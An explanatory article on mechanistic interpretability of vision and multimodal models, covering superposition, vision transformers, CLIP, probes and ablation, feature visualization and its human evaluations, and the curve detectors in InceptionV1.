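# Mechanistic interpretability of vision and multimodal models

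## Image networks, their parts and the methods used to study them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network consists of layers of simple arithmetic. An automatic training procedure sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, called weights, and there are often many millions of them. Anyone with a copy of the network can look at the weights, but there is no record of what each one is for. Researchers try to work this out by examining parts of the network singly or in small groups, forming a hypothesis about what each part computes, and testing it by experiment.

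Much of the early work was on networks that classify photographs. The field now also includes networks that match images with text, answer questions about images, or process sound.

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights over an image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. For example, a grid might have three rows, each holding the weights −1, 0 and +1. Over a patch that is dark on the left (pixel value 0) and bright on the right (pixel value 1), the sum is 3. Over a patch of even brightness it is 0, and over a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right it is −3. The network then applies a simple function to each sum, usually the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Only the first patch now gives a response, so the grid and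 the ReLU together detect a vertical edge with its bright side on the right.

Sliding one grid over the whole image produces a map of numbers that shows where such edges occur. This map is a channel, and a layer has many channels, each with its own weights. Because a channel uses the same weights at every position, it counts as a single unit. In a fully connected layer, where every output depends on every input, each neuron is a unit. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given input. From the second layer on, the grids slide over the previous layer's channels instead of over pixels, so later units can combine edges into curves, and curves into larger shapes.

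A much-studied example is InceptionV1, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. In 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of short articles aimed at examining the network's roughly 10,000 neurons one by one.

### Features, circuits and the claims of "Zoom In"

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the opening essay of that series, made three claims about neural networks.

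They claimed, first, that features are the fundamental unit of a network and correspond to directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or a wheel. In a layer with three units, the three activations are the coordinates of a point in space. A feature that only the first unit represents lies along the direction (1, 0, 0), while one that the first two units represent equally lies along (1, 1, 0). A stricter definition of "feature" is hard to give. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last and admitted that it is slightly circular.

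The second claim is that features form circuits, which are sets of features and the weights that connect them. For example, one unit in the middle layers of InceptionV1 detects cars. Its incoming weights raise its activation for windows in the upper part of its grid and for wheels in the lower part. Olah and colleagues stressed that such an account is falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

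The third claim, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay offered only what it called anecdotal evidence for this claim. A couple of low-level features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several convolutional architectures and in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive, but the third was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues also reported that some researchers disputed their first claim, holding that image networks rely mainly on texture or local patterns, and that units which seem to detect a meaningful object may respond to something only correlated with it.

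### Units with several meanings

Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such units make circuits hard to follow. If a unit with five meanings feeds another with five, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

Olah and colleagues found a possible cause in the layer after the car unit. The weights into that layer spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, and the layer has no pure car detector. They called this superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by spreading each feature over many units.

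An example from a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, shows how two features can share a single number. Let f₁ be 1 when the first feature is present and 0 otherwise, and f₂ likewise for the second. The network stores only the difference:

h = f₁ − f₂

ReLU(h) then recovers f₁, and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, as long as at most one feature is present. When both are present, h is 0 and both appear absent. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this error happens with probability p², which is one input in 400 for p = 0.05. The scheme therefore works when features are rare. It also needs the ReLU, because the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained however rare the features are.

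A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, though. Two units can store two features along perpendicular directions that lie at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Shi and colleagues point out that each unit then responds to both features even though the features do not overlap. The clearest demonstration of superposition comes from small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained on synthetic data, and they considered it very unclear how much of the result generalizes to real networks.

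### Transformers and the residual stream

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) then applied the approach to language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They tried to do for transformers, the architecture of models such as GPT-3, what researchers had tried to do for InceptionV1 in the Circuits thread. Olah was an author of both works.

A transformer operates on a sequence of vectors, one for each token, which in text is a word or a piece of a word. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. It contains several heads, each of which takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. The MLP is a small fully connected network that acts on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector already at each position. The running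 sum of the starting vector and everything the layers have added so far is called the residual stream.

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, had already shown that a nearly standard transformer can classify images. Their vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a vector with a learned linear map. An image of H by W pixels with patches of P by P pixels gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The model adds a learned position embedding to each vector to mark the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the start of the sequence, and this vector does not come from any patch. After the last layer, the classifier takes only the class token as input, so information about the image has to reach that token through attention.

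If z is the residual stream before a layer and LN a normalization step, the layer computes:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′))

The smallest model in the paper has 12 layers, so its final class token, before the last normalization, is a sum of 25 vectors: the starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 MLP outputs. Each attention output is a sum over 12 heads. Researchers can therefore ask how much a particular head contributed to the score for "dog".

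A convolutional network builds the neighbourhood of pixels into every layer, whereas a ViT has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. The coordinates of a ViT's residual stream also have no special meaning. In the simplified transformers that Elhage and colleagues analysed, rotating the stream and adjusting the matrices that read from and write to it would leave the output unchanged. A single coordinate is therefore a poor candidate for a feature, and studies of transformers tend to examine heads, MLP neurons and learned directions instead.

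### CLIP and its contrastive loss

An ordinary classifier can only choose from a fixed list of classes. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) removed this limit with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP has an image encoder, which is either a convolutional network or a ViT, and a text encoder, which is a transformer. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and the image and text embeddings have the same number of dimensions. CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text.

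Training proceeds in batches of N matching pairs. Let Iᵢ be the embedding of image i and Tⱼ that of text j, all scaled to length 1, so that the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The score of a pairing is

sᵢⱼ = eᵗ (Iᵢ · Tⱼ)

where t is a number that the model learns along with its weights. The loss, which training makes as small as possible, is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ ( log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) )

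The first logarithm concerns choosing the right text for image i from all N texts, and the second concerns choosing the right image for text i from all N images. Suppose a batch holds a photograph of a dog and one of a car, each with its caption, and that the cosine similarity is 0.3 for matching pairs and 0.1 for the others. At the start of training eᵗ is about 14, which gives the right caption a probability of about 0.95. Without the factor eᵗ it would be only 0.55. The real batches held 32,768 pairs. The loss depends on how much better the right pairing scores than the wrong ones, so adding the same amount to every similarity would not change the loss.

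CLIP can classify an image by embedding the class names as text and picking the name whose embedding is closest to the image's. This way, it matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, without training on any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

### Language models that take in images

CLIP compares images with texts but cannot write an answer. A vision-language model (VLM) can, because it joins an image encoder to a language model through a connector. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, introduced, is a simple case. A ViT from CLIP turns the image into a grid of vectors Z, and a matrix W converts each of them to the length of the language model's word embeddings:

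H = W · Z

The vectors in H are the visual tokens. The language model, Vicuna, receives them in one sequence with the tokens of the user's question and generates its answer one token at a time.

Liu and colleagues first trained only W, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of instructions and responses. The image encoder's weights never changed, so a finding about that encoder's internals in CLIP also applies to the encoder inside LLaVA. According to *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), the later LLaVA-1.5 replaces W with a two-layer MLP, and its encoder accepts images of 336 by 336 pixels. With 14-pixel patches, each image has 24 × 24 = 576 patches.

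Models of this kind helped to bring the field back to images. The organisers of a 2025 workshop argued in their project description, Manifund's *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, that the shift towards language models had left a gap in the understanding of vision models, and that multimodal models needed tools that work for both vision and language. The workshop took place in June at CVPR, a large annual conference on computer vision, and its papers appear in CVPR's *Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* (2025). CVPR's *How Do Vision Models Work?* (2026) is a follow-up.

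### Probes, interventions and attribution

Some methods only observe a network, while others change something inside it and measure the effect. The two kinds of method can support different claims. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that the activations carry some information about the feature. The fifth requires an intervention on the feature that changes the network's behaviour through the proposed pathway, and the sixth requires an explanation that predicts the results of changes it was not fitted to.

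A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer, without altering the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to ResNet-50 and trained them to predict the ImageNet class. The error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last block of layers. A successful probe shows a correlation. The information is present in a form that a linear classifier can extract, but the network may not use it. Probes can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probes' error from 8% to 2%. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent either, since a linear probe on the number h in the superposition example would miss half of each feature's variance.

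Ablation removes a component, typically by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures how the output changes. This is evidence of cause. The size of the effect can mislead, however, because zero may be a value that the component never takes in normal operation, and some of the damage then comes from the unnatural value itself. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado, at the 2026 CVPR workshop, put a finding of this sort in their title: *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*. (Registers are extra tokens that, like the class token, belong to no patch.)

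Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. Suppose a VLM answers "dog" for one photograph and "cat" for another. If copying one layer's activation from the cat run into the dog run changes the answer to "cat", that activation causally affects which animal the model names. The network produced the inserted activation on a real input, although it may fit badly with the rest of the run. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) combined patching with ablation in three families of VLMs to find which components determine the answer when an image contradicts memorized knowledge.

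The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an activation from an earlier layer. In a ViT, one can pass the class token from layer 6 of 12 to the final classifier and see which classes score highest at that point. In a VLM, the method produces a ranking of words. It assumes that the earlier layer encodes information in the same directions as the last one. Because the method is observational, a word it ranks highly may play no part in the final answer.

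Attribution assigns each pixel a score for its contribution to an output, usually shown as a heat map over the image. Alain and Bengio describe one such technique, relevance propagation, which divides a fixed quantity of relevance among the features of each layer, working back to the pixels. A heat map does not by itself establish that the high-scoring pixels caused the output, and testing this requires changing the image. In a 2016 experiment cited by Alain and Bengio, Binder and colleagues corrupted the pixels with the highest scores and found that performance suffered more than when they corrupted pixels at random.

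## Feature visualization and the tests of whether it can be trusted

To learn what one channel of InceptionV1 detects, a researcher can run many photographs through the network and look at dataset examples, the ones that activate the channel most. Feature visualization instead uses optimization to make a new image that activates the channel as strongly as possible. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, and *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) developed the version used in the Circuits thread and most of the experiments below. Those experiments measured how much such images help people understand a unit, and the benefit was smaller than many researchers had assumed.

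### Activation maximization

The procedure, activation maximization, leaves the weights of the trained network fixed and changes the image. It begins with random noise. At each step a program computes the gradient of the unit's activation a(x) with respect to the image x. The gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased. The program then moves the image a little way along the gradient, with a step size η:

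x ← x + η ∇a(x)

For example, suppose a unit has only two input pixels, with weights 3 and 4, so that a(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and the image's length, √(x₁² + x₂²), can be at most 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. If the noise image is (0.1, −0.2), its activation is −0.5. Steps of η = 0.1 lead to (0.4, 0.2) and then (0.7, 0.6), with activations of 2 and 4.5. The next step would reach (1, 1), which is too long, so the program shrinks it to (0.71, 0.71), where the activation is 4.95. Further steps bring the image closer to (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. This is the maximum for any allowed input, because the image has the full length and points in the same direction as the weights.

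Without the limit on length, the image would keep growing. Instead of a fixed limit, one can subtract a penalty:

x* = argmax [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x* is the image that makes the expression in brackets largest, R(x) measures some undesirable property of the image, and λ sets how strongly to penalize it. In the example, if R(x) is the squared length of x, λ = 2.5 again gives (0.6, 0.8), while λ = 5 gives (0.3, 0.4) and reduces the activation to 2.5.

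In a deep network the gradient changes from image to image, so the procedure finds a local maximum, an image that small changes cannot improve but that may not be the best overall. Different starting noise can lead to different results. The target can also be a channel's average over all positions, a direction in a layer's activations, or the score for a class. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, explain why it is better to maximize a class's raw score than its probability. The probability of "dog" can rise because the scores of all other classes fall, so an image with a high probability may contain little evidence of a dog.

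### From noise to recognizable images

On a real network, this procedure alone produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that activate the unit very strongly. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, and changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in activation. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, the gradient is often strongest for high-frequency patterns, meaning those that change from one pixel to the next. This is partly because many layers move their grid by more than one pixel at a time or merge neighbouring values, and both leave checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not claim to understand the effect fully, but they thought it was closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that cause a network to misclassify them.

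One of the many remedies researchers have tried is to let R(x) be the total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 3, while a row with 0, 0, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty suppresses noise, but it also weakens genuine edges.

With a Fourier parameterization, the program represents the image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations to fine stripes, and adjusts the coefficients of these waves instead of the pixels. A scaling factor makes the broad patterns change faster, though fine patterns can still form if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. The local maxima stay the same, but the program tends to end up at different ones.

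The program randomly shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step. This in effect maximizes the average activation over many transformed copies, so a pattern that produces high activation only at one exact alignment of pixels adds little to the average.

A generator prior goes further by limiting the search to images that a second network can produce. This network, trained to produce realistic images, turns a short vector z into an image G(z), and the program searches for the best z. The results can look like photographs, but it is hard to tell what comes from the unit and what comes from the generator. For example, if a unit responded only to fur, a generator that had learned to draw animals might still produce a whole dog. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that methods that steer an image generator with text prompts lose information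 when they turn images into prompts.

All of these make a single image more natural. But one image may show only one of the things a unit responds to, so the diversity term penalizes similarity between several images optimized at once. For one unit in InceptionV1, this produced several types of ball. For another, it produced cats, foxes and cars, which suggests that the unit is polysemantic. The penalty can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

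Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) replaced the penalty with a constraint in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Each wave in the Fourier description has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase, which sets its position. People recognize objects mainly from the phases. The method, MACO, fixes every magnitude at its average over natural photographs and optimizes only the phases, which removes λ and halves the number of values to adjust. Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 64 to 96% of the MACO images made for one vision transformer, compared with 25 to 61% of the images made with the older Fourier method.

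In Fel and colleagues' method, making images look more natural lowered activation. Removing the method's random crops and noise raised the class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less similar to natural ones. The researchers also pointed out that some visualizations may need to look unnatural. A network can rely on a feature that rarely appears in isolation in ordinary photographs, and a constraint that keeps the image natural may hide that feature.

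### Vision transformers

The feature visualization settings that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used on InceptionV1 do not carry over well to ViTs. Fel and colleagues found that the older Fourier method failed on modern networks however many random transformations they added. Its images for a ViT had far more energy in high frequencies than ImageNet photographs do, which was not the case for older convolutional networks such as VGG. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, judged that no generally accepted method for ViTs existed. They decided against using one by Ghiasi and colleagues because one of its steps seemed hard to justify.

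Zhu and Cangelosi have since produced images for the first five layers of a ViT with 86 million parameters. The early layers gave fine dots and stripes, and the fifth gave complex patterns that covered the whole image. They did not test these images with human participants. Their targets are also questionable, because they maximized single coordinates of the model's hidden states. A single coordinate may not correspond to any feature, for the reason Elhage and colleagues gave about the residual stream.

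Dataset examples need some adaptation for ViTs too. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that early-layer directions from a learned dictionary often responded to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one. It is hard to tell from the whole image what such a feature detects, so the study displayed the most strongly activating patches instead.

### How well people predict a unit's response

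If a visualization explains a unit, a person who sees it should be able to predict which other images will activate that unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants looked at reference images that gave a channel of InceptionV1 extreme activations. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. In the main experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82% with synthetic references and 92% with natural ones. Without references, it was close to chance. Participants also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with natural references than with synthetic ones.

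A second experiment, with 23 participants, found no significant difference between experts and lay people. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% for synthetic and 73% for natural images. Performance was not significantly better on channels that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had singled out as interpretable than on random ones, so hand-picked channels did not explain the result.

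Synthetic images evidently carry real information about a unit, but the comparison favoured natural references in one respect, because the references and the correct answers were photographs from the same dataset and the same extreme of the unit's activation. If a channel responded to wheels, and most photographs of wheels also showed roads, a participant could succeed by looking for roads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had argued that optimization is valuable because it separates the cause of a response from things that merely accompany it.

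Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that argument. They took photographs that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and made two copies of each, with a 90-by-90-pixel square covering a different part. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. In total, 323 online participants and two of the authors completed over 12,000 trials. After excluding participants who failed checks on attention and care, Zimmermann and colleagues analysed 7,350 trials.

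People chose correctly in 60% of trials without reference images, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with natural images, blurred natural images or a mixture of natural and synthetic images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have been correct in 63% of trials. The reference images therefore helped a little, but the synthetic ones had no special advantage. A fixed square cannot cover an irregular feature precisely, which may have hidden some differences between the methods.

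Fel and colleagues later ran a similar test with 174 participants on class units in the output layers of three networks, one of them a ViT. People who saw MACO images did significantly better than people who saw images from the older method. The results of this second group did not differ significantly from those of people who saw no images. So part of the weakness may come from the older method rather than from visualization itself. However, each unit in this test stands for a named class, such as "white shark". It is still unknown whether MACO images help people as much with hidden units, whose meaning nobody knows in advance.

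### Larger models and an automated score

There was reason to expect larger networks to be easier to understand, because with more units they could give each feature its own unit and would need less superposition. In *Scale Alone*, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the two-photograph test on nine models, with 6.8 to 89 million parameters and training sets of one million to 400 million images. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed all quality checks.

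With natural references, people scored around 80% for every model. They scored no higher on any of the newer models than on InceptionV1, the smallest and oldest of the nine, and they scored lower on two newer architectures, ConvNeXt and a ViT. Synthetic references were less helpful than natural ones throughout. They helped more on a ResNet-50 made resistant to adversarial examples than on an ordinary one, but still less than natural references did.

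In the standard test, participants judge photographs from the very top and bottom of the unit's range. In a harder version, the researchers drew the photographs from the 99th percentile of activations instead. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance, so what participants had learned about the extremes did not extend far below them. These photographs still activate the unit more than nearly all others do. The distribution of activations also tapered off smoothly, with no separate peak at the top, so there was no sign that the unit was doing something different at the 99th percentile.

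Human tests on this scale are expensive. In a later study, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look to people. For each query photograph, the program takes its average similarity to the strongly activating references and subtracts its average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Call the result Δ₊ for the photograph that activates the unit strongly and Δ₋ for the one that activates it weakly. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

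p = σ( α (Δ₊ − Δ₋) )

where α is a constant fitted to human results and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. When the two photographs fit the references equally well, p is 0.5. The average of p over 20 such choices is the unit's machine interpretability score.

The score correlated with human results for individual units at 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. It also predicted results for untested units. Zimmermann and colleagues selected some with very high or very low scores, and 236 new participants found the high-scoring units much easier than the low-scoring ones.

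They then applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 models, which would have cost over a billion dollars with human participants. InceptionV1 was the most interpretable model by this measure. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. When a ResNet-50 was trained, its score rose sharply during the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy continued to improve. This may be because the network first learns simple detectors, such as those for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. Wider layers, however, tended to have higher scores, which fits the idea that a shortage of units leads to superposition.

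A high score means only that the photographs that most activate a unit look alike, because the analyses mainly used dataset examples instead of synthetic images. Even the untrained ResNet-50 scored well above chance, apparently because its random units responded to colour. Both the human and the automated comparisons also evaluate single units. If a large model stores features along other directions, its features could be clearer than these scores suggest.

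### Altered networks

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a visualization can completely fail to reflect the unit it came from. The human studies had assumed that this does not happen. The researchers altered InceptionV1 so that it treated photographs almost exactly as before but responded differently to the artificial images that arise during optimization. They could then make the visualization of each class unit in the last layer show whatever they chose, such as the image belonging to a different class or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another technique, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization without changing the network's accuracy.

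This shows that a unit's visualization and its behaviour on photographs can be entirely independent. A regulator could not rely on visualizations to find out what a company's network does, because the company could have altered them. The experiment does not show whether anything similar happens in networks that nobody has tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues regarded it as a proof of concept and examined ordinary networks separately.

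### How an ordinary network processes the images

Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If the visualization for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats in photographs, the visualization and the photographs should activate similar units in the layers leading up to the last. The researchers used a rank correlation to compare the activations for visualizations and photographs in each layer. They scaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes, such as a cat and an aeroplane.

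In the first two thirds of the layers, the visualizations scored close to 0. The "cat" visualization produced activations about as similar to those for a photograph of a pizza as to those for a photograph of a cat. The similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the earliest layers would be expected because a synthetic image has unusual colours and textures. But the middle layers contain units that respond to parts of objects, and a useful visualization should activate the same units as a photograph does.

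Geirhos and colleagues concluded that these visualizations do not explain how the network processes natural images. Their test is strong evidence against using the visualizations to explain the whole route from pixels to class. It does not establish how far to trust visualizations of units in early layers, because it covered only class units and only the method from 2017. Some mismatch may also be harmless, because photographs of the same class often share a background, which a visualization that isolated the cause of a response would leave out.

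### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any method based on a unit's extreme activations, including a better algorithm that might pass this test. They treat the unit as a function f whose inputs are images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assume an ideal visualization that gives the images with the highest and lowest activations, x_max and x_min, and the activations themselves, f_max and f_min. They then ask how well someone with only this information can predict f(x) for other images.

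One can always guess the midpoint, (f_max + f_min)/2, for every image. The error is then never more than half the unit's range. The theorem establishes that no other way of using the visualization can guarantee anything better. For every unit f and every rule for making predictions, there is another unit f′ with exactly the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f′_max − f′_min) / 2

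This holds when f can be any function, and also when f is restricted to neural networks, trained neural networks, or functions that only rise as pixel values rise. In each case, the visualization cannot even guarantee a correct answer to whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum of f.

Two linear units with two pixels show why. One has weights 3 and 4, as before, and the other has weights 6 and 1. With each pixel between 0 and 1, both units reach their maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualizations are identical. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit gives 3 and the second gives 6. The midpoint of the range is 3.5, so the activation is closer to the minimum for the first unit and closer to the maximum for the second. In the earlier example, the limit on the image's length made the best input point in the direction of the weights. Because we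 knew the unit was linear, we could work out both weights from that input and its activation of 5.

Geirhos and colleagues found guarantees only under very strong assumptions, such as a linear function of a single input value. If the function changes very slowly from image to image, there is a weaker guarantee about whether its value for a given image is closer to its maximum or its minimum. However, the theorem concerns the worst case over all possible images, including ones that never occur in practice. The 82% accuracy that Borowski and colleagues measured is compatible with the theorem, because a method can be useful on average without any guarantee. Researchers can also examine weights and photographs, which the theorem does not cover.

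### Reading visualizations with dataset examples

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert were right about causes in one sense, because a unit's activation depends only on the image, so the synthetic image's contents do cause the high activation. But something else may drive the unit in photographs, and the regularizer may have added details that the unit ignores. The occlusion experiment gave no evidence that people learn more about causes from synthetic images than from photographs.

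The usual reply is that visualizations should be used alongside dataset examples, as *Feature Visualization* already did. A single optimized image for one unit seemed to show the top of a dog's head, but a more diverse set included some images without eyes, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur texture. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

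Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining feature visualizations with dataset examples, although they note that people can manipulate dataset examples too. The occlusion experiment tested a version of this in its mixed condition, where participants saw five natural and four synthetic references. The mix helped them no more than either kind alone. In the dog example, the combination helped because one source could be used to correct a hypothesis drawn from the other. Participants could hardly do that with a few seconds per trial and no way to look up more images.

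Choosing which synthetic image to show also requires judgement. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximization to a model of responses in the human brain. For a region known to respond to faces, the image with the highest activation was not the one that looked most like a face. The study recommends choosing by eye among images from several runs. This gives more recognizable pictures, but when researchers don't already know what a region responds to, it lets them pick the image that fits their expectations.

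Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it. Visualizations are practical for exploration because they require no search through a large dataset and work for any direction in a layer's activations. *SALVE* (2025) used visualizations to inspect features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into directions from a learned dictionary. *Probing the Probes* (2025) used them on directions associated with concepts such as "boat" and "horse", and found the images consistent with the photographs that best matched each concept. In both cases the visualization suggests what a direction may represent, but confirming it requires other evidence, such as the measured responses and weights that researchers collected for the curve units of InceptionV1.

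## Curve detectors in InceptionV1

Ten units in layer 3b of InceptionV1 respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each unit at a different orientation. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) considered them probably the best characterized neurons in the network. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others in the Circuits project spent months studying them, and did much of the most detailed work on one, 3b:379 (unit 379 of layer 3b).

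They chose curves partly because of the dispute over whether units detect meaningful objects. Curves lie between edges, whose detectors most researchers accepted, and things like ears or faces, whose detectors many doubted. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, and the units are only a few layers from the pixels, so researchers can trace their connections back to the input. Training rewarded InceptionV1 only for naming the right class, so nothing required it to develop a unit for curves.

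### Four claims and seven kinds of evidence

"This unit detects curves" can mean several things, and the Circuits team separated four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself raises the unit's activation, rather than something that tends to appear alongside curves.
- Generality: the unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- Purity: the unit has no unrelated second function, so it is not polysemantic.
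- Family: the ten units detect rotated versions of the same curve and together cover all angles.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence that a unit detects a particular feature. Four concern how the unit responds to dataset examples, rotated images, drawings made for the purpose, and images made by feature visualization. The other three concern the circuit: whether the weights into the unit form a sensible method of detecting the feature, whether later units use its output sensibly, and whether a person can write a working copy by hand. None of these methods is specific to curves, and several come from research on animal vision.

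### Causality

Feature visualization produced curves for every unit in the family, even when the team added a diversity term. This is evidence that curves can make these units respond strongly, but not that curves cause their strong responses to photographs.

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate 3b:379 show clocks, but attribution, which the team used to find out which parts of a photograph were responsible, showed that the unit responds to the curves and not to clocks as such. Before the ReLU, the unit's value is approximately a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, 3a. If one unit in 3a has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1 to the sum. Another with an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.2 contributes −0.6. When the team calculated these contributions for each photograph and used feature visualization to draw the 3a features with the largest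 contributions, positive or negative, the drawings showed curves.

The visualizations also unexpectedly showed small lines sticking out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The curve detectors respond slightly more strongly when these lines are present. This "combing" occurs in line detectors and in curve detectors from many models, including ones trained on photographs of places. It may reflect real objects, such as wheels with spokes or clocks with marks around the rim. It may also be a side effect of how the network builds the detectors, because edge detectors in an early layer receive negative weights from detectors of perpendicular lines. The team did not favour either explanation. When they used the curve detectors to trace curves in photographs, combing added unwanted lines.

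### Purity, and two ways of counting

A visualization shows only what activates a unit most strongly, so it could miss a second function that appears at lower activations. To check for this, Cammarata sampled more than 800 images, taking the same number from each interval of 100 on 3b:379's activation scale, and labelled them by hand without seeing their activations. He labelled each image as a curve at about the orientation 3b:379 detects, an imperfect curve (for instance, one that was too flat or interrupted by a corner), a curve more than 45 degrees away from that orientation, or unrelated.

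The labels separated cleanly by activation. The strongest activations came from good curves and the weaker ones from imperfect curves. Images with activations near zero mostly showed straight lines or no arc, and the most negative pre-ReLU values came from curves at the wrong angle.

Sampling equally from each interval hides how rare strong activations are. Across the dataset, 3b:379 has an average value of about −200 before the ReLU and is active (above zero) in only 11% of cases. Among those cases, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises, so the strong responses to clear curves are too rare to see on a plot of activation frequency. Most of the images that Cammarata's labels would count as curves also fall where the unit is inactive or only weakly active, so by this measure it hardly looks like a curve detector.

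The team's alternative was to weight each activation by its size. If p(a) is the probability of activation a, the unit's expected value is the sum of a · p(a) over all activations. If c(a) is the fraction of labelled images at activation a that show a curve or an imperfect curve, the share of the expected value due to curves is

Σ a · p(a) · c(a) / Σ a · p(a)

For 3b:379, this share was 55%.

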